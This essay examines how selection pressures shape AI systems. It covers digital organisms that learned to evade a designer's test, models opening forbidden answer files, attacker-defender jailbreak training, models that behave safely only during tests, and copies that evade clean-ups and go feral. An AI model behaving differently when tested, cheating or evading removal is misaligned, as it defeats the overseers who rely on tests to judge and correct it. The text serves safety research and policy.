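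Agents can evolve to evade a designer's tests without language or foresight. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria made the test look like the real environment, they evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so some passed by luck. Ofria solved the problem by tracking the reproduction rate in the real environment.

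The AI company Goodfire measures activity inside the model, where cheating may be harder to disguise. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. After ordinary training, the models opened the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe, a small program that recognises internal activity associated with cheating, to penalise that activity during training. The company says this sharply reduced cheating, but it has used the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest systems. Soubki and colleagues warn that training may also change how a model represents a concept. A falling probe reading could therefore mean that the model cheats less, or that the probe no longer recognises its cheating.

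### Choosing opponents and selecting groups

Designers can steer selection by changing the opponents or partners that agents train with, even if the reward stays the same, because these other agents determine which behaviours earn it. This is one of the better-tested methods, and it helped in both Core War and Overcooked. But it prepares agents only for the range of behaviour they encounter in training. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new variants of an attack it had learned to beat.

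Another option is to select whole groups, so that an agent can't be chosen for gains made at its neighbours' expense. One example comes from breeding hens. In crowded cages, breeding from the best individual layers can favour birds that harm their cage-mates. The animal geneticist William Muir instead kept related hens together and selected families by how well the whole cage did. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), he reported that annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% in two generations, while eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

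DeepMind's shared reward networks worked on the same principle. The method needs someone who can decide which groups are copied, and it doesn't discourage a group from exploiting outsiders. Sales agents selected as a team for total revenue could become perfectly cooperative with each other and more dishonest with customers.

### Contracts and sanctions

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) added contracts to multi-agent learning, so that agents can change their rewards by agreement. One agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what each agent does, the others accept or refuse, and an accepted contract binds everyone.

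In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both sign a contract under which a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2:

| Payoff to a player who | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3 | 2 |
| defects | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now yields 1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does. Each player also has a reason to sign the contract, because mutual cooperation gives each of them 3 and mutual defection gives each of them 1. Christoffersen and colleagues proved more generally that if agents can observe everything that matters and the range of permitted contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium of the game with contracts achieves the highest possible total payoff.

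The main weakness of these contracts is that agents may not observe every defection. If they detect only a quarter of defections, the expected payment is a quarter of the agreed one, so the agreed payment must be more than 4 to deter anyone. Agents also may not find the equilibrium that the theorem describes, and contracts failed with two of the models in *CoopEval*'s stag hunt.

Sanctions work without the consent of the agents they apply to. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested them on language models that ran competing firms in a simulated market and could earn more by restricting supply together. Public rules defined violations and penalties, and a separate program enforced them. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A prohibition in the prompt, with no penalty, brought no reliable improvement. Like penalties in training, however, sanctions reward any form of collusion that the rules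 don't recognise.

### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers can also use an arms race to make a model safer. Language models refuse many dangerous requests, but users can often get past a refusal by rewording the request. Developers usually respond by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them, but this leaves the model vulnerable to new attacks.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both sides:

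1. As attacker, the model rewrites a request to get a harmful answer.
2. As defender, it responds to the rewritten request.
3. Another language model judges whether the response is harmful.
4. The attacker earns reward if it is, and the defender earns reward if it isn't.

Training updates the model as both attacker and defender, so attacks and defences improve together. If every request has a safe response, the defender can always avoid losing, so at a Nash equilibrium of this zero-sum game it would answer every possible attack safely.

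In tests, attackers trained this way produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied than those of attackers trained against a fixed defender. Defenders trained this way were 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025) applied the idea to teams of agents that solve tasks together. Attacks on these agents succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with up to 38% for agents with other defences, and the agents remained about as good at their tasks.

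A defender that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so training also has to reward helpful responses to harmless requests. Self-RedTeam let the attacker and defender reason privately before responding, which reduced unnecessary refusals.

The guarantee holds only at the equilibrium, and nobody can check that training has reached it. KataGo's rounds of attack and defence followed a similar plan in a game with exact rules and an infallible judge, and a new attacker still won many games. Language allows far more attacks than Go, and the judges of responses make mistakes, so an unsafe response that is judged safe earns the same reward as a safe one.

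A defence therefore needs testing by attackers that had no part in its training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of various kinds with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacker-defender training makes known kinds of attack less likely to succeed, but the developer can't use it to measure how vulnerable the defender still is.

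### What to measure during a run

Forecasts of new behaviour are unreliable, so designers have to look for it during training. Soubki and colleagues recommend measuring unwanted traits throughout training, not just at the end. In their own runs, some internal features moved away from their starting levels only briefly. A final test would have missed those changes, and it would not have shown which part of the training caused the lasting ones.

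Designers should also monitor traits unrelated to the reward, such as tone, language, willingness to refuse and the length of written reasoning. They should keep at least one measure of each important trait out of training, because a detector used to supply a penalty no longer provides independent evidence. Human graders, a second detector or tasks with known answers can then show whether the trait has disappeared or only become harder to detect.

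Designers also need a control without selection, such as the random choice of parents that Pilgrim and colleagues used. With a single model, they can assign rewards at random instead. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Spurious Rewards* with a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Random rewards didn't produce comparable gains in models from other families. Without the random-reward control, the researchers would have attributed almost all of Qwen's improvement to rewarding correct answers.

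Designers need to repeat training with different random seeds because a single run can't show how likely a trait was to develop. If an unwanted behaviour develops in 20% of runs, the chance of missing it is 80% with one run and 33% with five, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi note that randomness in exploration, in the environment and in the training updates makes multi-agent runs difficult to compare. Replicator models average this randomness away, so they can't replace repeated runs.

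Large developers can't easily afford 14 runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for one model that took four weeks on about 10,500 processors and produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Repeating only the beginning would be cheaper. If early luck decides which traits take hold, as in Geodesic's toy models, a developer could start several short runs from the same point, compare their traits and continue with the best one. Geodesic lists this as an open question for language models. Choosing among runs is also a form of selection. A developer who keeps the run that looks safest on one test will tend to pick runs that happen to do well on that test, and needs a different test to check whether the chosen model is safer.

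## Whether competing AI systems in the world are bred or evolve unsupervised

In a training run, the designers' rules determine which agents the program copies and which it deletes. Outside the laboratory, AI systems compete for users, money and computing power without a designer setting the rules. A company drops a model that sells badly, a programmer adapts one that a colleague recommended, and a customer switches to a cheaper assistant. Such choices make some AI systems more common than others, as selection does in an experiment. But an experiment's results apply outside the laboratory only if the people choosing favour what the experimenters rewarded. Theorists disagree about how long people will keep making these choices.

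### The case for selfish AI

Hendrycks bases his forecast of deceptive, power-seeking agents on three premises:

1. AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, unequal copying and heredity.
2. Competition will weaken human choice. Companies and armies that check everything their AI systems do will lose to rivals that don't.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and AI development lacks the special circumstances in which it favours altruism.

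He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Heredity doesn't require direct copying, since developers who train a model from scratch often reuse the design and data of a successful predecessor. Hendrycks supports the second by imagining a company whose AI system has written good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. Because checking takes time and nothing has gone wrong, the company starts giving vaguer instructions and eventually gives the system a bank account. He also points out that people could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but can't read the workings of the more capable systems that came later. This history is evidence that developers give up transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems are selfish.

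For the third premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that breaks it whenever the expected fines are smaller than the profits. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it should earn at least as much. However, this assumes that the second agent judges its chances well and that no customer would pay more for an agent that always obeys the law.

Hendrycks also defines "selfish" broadly: an AI system is selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. He says that a system that automates a job and leaves a person unemployed is often selfish. Evidence that AI systems are selfish in this sense doesn't show that they will seize power.

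### The case for domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, approve and release.

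They add that AI development is far from a typical case of natural selection, because engineers make large, planned changes rather than the small, undirected ones that natural selection works through. Companies also borrow ideas from their rivals, so a trait can pass from one line of models to another.

Competition doesn't necessarily make a product more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers cared about safety and regulators set standards. This comparison only partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because plane crashes are public, whereas customers may never notice that an AI system gave them worse advice to please them, in which case they can't punish the company that sold it.

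Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI systems have so many uses that regulators can't easily list the possible failures in advance, and engineers don't understand how the systems work inside. They answer that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genetics. But they also say that this lack of understanding sometimes made breeding go wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

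They also warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs. Their argument therefore counts only against the claim that selection will make AI selfish. An unselfish system can still do great damage if the people who choose it want something harmful or measure the wrong thing. In the simulated arithmetic market, for example, a charge for words was enough to make the calculators nearly useless.

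### Tierra and the ecosystem setting

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two settings in *Evolvable AI* (2026), whose abstract The Living Library reprints. In a breeder setting, people choose the criteria and control copying. In an ecosystem setting, success depends on an open environment, and human control erodes. The three argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem setting reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

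Thomas Ray's Tierra was a world of self-copying programs. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that a program copied itself one instruction at a time into a new stretch of memory, and then the original and the copy both did the same. When the memory was full, the system removed older programs to make room. No one scored the programs, so their success depended only on surviving and copying themselves.

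Ray expected to tinker with Tierra for years before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Parasites used other programs' copying code, and those programs evolved resistance. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, hyper-parasites appeared that stole the parasites' processing time. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) reports that social behaviour and cheating followed.

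Tierra shows that cheating can evolve when no designer wants it, but not that it reliably does. Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee had little success evolving complex behaviour in their earlier world of interacting digital organisms, described in 1970. They concluded that variation and selection aren't necessarily enough to produce it, even within an ecosystem. Ray had also designed Tierra's instructions so that programs could tolerate random errors, which are more likely to break ordinary software.

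Language models might remove that obstacle. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, *Evolvable AI* argues that a language model could predict what it needs in order to replicate, then find suitable code and add it to itself. Bacteria similarly acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich treat such borrowing as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian. Borrowing does blur the lines of descent, but it also lets a harmful trait spread to systems that would never have evolved it themselves.

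#### Breeding for intelligence

Boudry's 2026 essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds at length to *Evolvable AI*. One disagreement is about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Evolvable AI* cites it as a step towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about this example, because agents that rewrote their own code gained no control over the tests.

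The disagreement about intelligence is harder to settle. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers select animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect how easily people can control them. Developers, they say, select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

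Chess programs are good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But they can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to email and servers can use its abilities in many other ways. The chess example also doesn't address the weaker worry that breeders may fail to notice a fault in a system more capable than they are, even if that system wants nothing.

### Many breeders

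Anyone can copy and modify an openly shared model, so users, hobbyists and rival companies all influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as closer to ecology than to breeding. Boudry points out that selection by many independent people is still breeding, as it was when thousands of people produced the traditional varieties of dogs and crops without any central plan. He adds that because breeders have different tastes, AI systems are less likely to all develop the same trait, such as a drive for dominance.

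The best data on this come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models there and traces which ones developers made from others. People did all of this copying, but they copied some models far more than others, which produced large family trees with very uneven branches. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, headed a family of 147 models spanning five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own.

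Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance among fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. They compared the models' descriptive labels, such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family had more similar labels than randomly chosen models. Unexpectedly, two offspring of one parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. This can happen if developers keep making the same changes. For example, if two developers each adapt a multilingual model for English only, both new models will have the same language label, which differs from the parent's.

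Three traits changed in a consistent direction from parents to offspring:

- Licences became more permissive, or moved to types that require later versions to stay open. Some changes departed from the terms of the parent's licence.
- Support for many languages gave way to support for English alone.
- Documentation became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text.

In the Price equation, these trends are part of transmission, because they describe how developers alter copies. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to show, for example, that English-only models have more offspring than multilingual ones. The traits are also only labels and documentation, which don't measure whether a model is honest or aggressive.

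Even so, the trends weaken Boudry's argument from diversity. Many developers worked without central direction, yet their models changed in the same ways, perhaps because the developers served the same market or had similar habits. We can't tell from labels whether the models would also converge on a harmful trait.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that even if a company selects for docility, later users may select for addictiveness or the ability to get past filters. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. The distinction matters because a regulator can fine a company for the traits it chooses to breed, but may have nobody to fine if those traits evolve unsupervised.

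### When a safety test does the selecting

Selection by safety tests is a useful case for comparing these positions, because people control every step and may still get a trait they don't want. Suppose developers test 100 candidate models and keep those that pass:

| Type of model | Candidates | Pass rate | Models that pass | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 90% | 45 | 80% |
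| Openly unsafe | 40 | 5% | 2 | 4% |
| Safe only during tests | 10 | 90% | 9 | 16% |

The test removes nearly all the openly unsafe models, which raises the share of models that merely look safe from 10% to 16%. The test can't distinguish these models from safe ones, so there are still five safe models for each one that merely looks safe.

A small commercial advantage could then let models that only look safe outnumber the safe ones. If they gain 10% more copies per round than safe models, perhaps because they cut corners that customers don't notice, this happens after 17 rounds. If a better test passes only 80% of them each round, compared with 90% of safe models, they lose ground because 1.1 × 80/90 is slightly less than 1.

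Hendrycks expects something like this, since he lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI system spread. Boudry and Friederich discuss a related objection, that an intelligent agent might work out how people select it and hide its selfish aims. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should prove. This is a good reply, but the models in the table need only behave differently in testing and in use, which requires no aims. The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves in Charles Ofria's test environment had no aims either.

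Boudry and Friederich also say that in a truly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers effectively selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. The table illustrates how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

#### Does observed deception count?

Boudry published a shorter version of his argument in the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote *Evolvable AI*, answered in July 2026 with *Reply to Boudry*. Deception was one of the main points of dispute. *Evolvable AI* had cited deceptive behaviour in current language models as a reason to doubt that breeders can tell which systems are safe. Boudry regards this behaviour as imitation, because models trained on human writing will produce deceptive text where a human character would deceive. *Reply to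 Boudry* argues that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it came from evolution or training.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology helps the deceiver's genes spread, whereas a language model in use has no such stake in deceiving anyone. Heylighen (2026) similarly argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms evolved drives because they must constantly maintain themselves, whereas a language model takes its goals from its user's prompt.

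A safety test can supply the stake that Boudry says is missing. If developers release and build on the models that pass, a model's future spread depends on how it behaves during the test. Models could then first acquire deceptive behaviour by imitating human writing, and the test could spread it. The deception seen so far is therefore evidence of variation, one of Lewontin's three conditions. It would be evidence of selection only if deceptive models had left more successors than honest ones.

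Boudry thinks the opposite is happening, because companies retrain models that deceive, and newer models score better on alignment tests. The retraining supports his view, but the scores are weaker evidence because models that only look safe would also score well.

Müller and colleagues also argue that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 typical uses would miss the failure about 90% of the time. If people used copies of the model 10 million times a day, they would fail about 100 times daily. Boudry replies that dog breeders also had to judge dogs by behaviour and appearance. But one dangerous dog threatens only the people near it, while every copy of a model has the same flaw.

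#### A simulation of imperfect tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this kind of selection. Each simulated AI system held a set of "beliefs", and each belief had one number for its effect on the safety test and another for its real value to the world. A belief was deceptive if it raised the test score but had negative value. Systems with higher test scores were more likely to have offspring.

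The result depended mainly on the correlation ρ between the two numbers. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

¼ − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% if the test is unrelated to real value, about 10% if ρ is 0.8, and zero if the match is perfect. With an unrelated test, selection raised the average share to 35%. This makes sense because half of the beliefs that raise the score of such a test are harmful, so keeping high scorers pushes the share towards 50%. Selecting more strongly made little difference to the final share in the simplest version.

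Eicher then tried improving the tests in a more complex version of the simulation. Gradually raising the correlation reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the systems' real value. When Eicher combined both changes with random mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and test scores held steady. Eicher concludes that the three measures work best together, but didn't test them in pairs, so one may be unnecessary. Eicher also invented the numbers assigned to beliefs, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how common deception will be in real models.

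### How close is unsupervised evolution?

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this copying did not result from evolution but could make evolution possible. For an ecosystem setting to arise, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete for long enough without people controlling which ones survived.

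*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues accept this difference but say they meant that people knew how new diseases could emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. On this reading, the comparison gives little indication of how soon AI might evolve unsupervised.

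Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice. The two sides agree that eliminating them would then be difficult, because an imperfect clean-up favours whatever evades it. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is evasive, and each clean-up removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. If the survivors multiply again after each clean-up, evasive copies make up 5% of the population after the first, 71% after the second and 99% after the third.

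Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down feral ones. The parasite comparison is reassuring only while feral systems depend on people, for instance for electricity and computer repairs. Boudry acknowledges that humans wiped out several large animal species, but he regards that as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones.

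Müller and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by invoking the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can also lead to deaths. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more clots.

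The Rio wording partly supports Boudry, since judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires counting its costs. But both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so their disagreement matters more for costlier measures, such as limits on openly shared models.

### Turning the distinction into a test

A regulator can't enforce a rule against "ecosystem settings" without a way to recognise one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system, together with its tools and surroundings, for five properties:

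1. It can create new copies or instances of itself.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
3. Something changes them, such as rewriting, further training or merging with another model.
4. Rewards, test scores, sales or survival favour some versions over others.
5. It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or other channels.

The list goes beyond Lewontin's conditions by including the means of escaping supervision, but it leaves out who controls the selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine seems to have at least the first four properties, although people chose its tests. Rana and Singh also call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they suggest are yes-or-no rules, such as no self-deployment without supervision and no independent purchase of cloud computing. They don't say how much change or persistence would be too much.

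Their most practical proposal is that developers of high-impact agents should keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model versions. If a model that had looked safe turned out not to be, investigators could use these records to find its descendants and withdraw them, though the records wouldn't reveal which models only look safe. On Hugging Face, where keeping records is largely voluntary, about a third of models have no documentation page, and a model's page tends to be shorter than its parent's.
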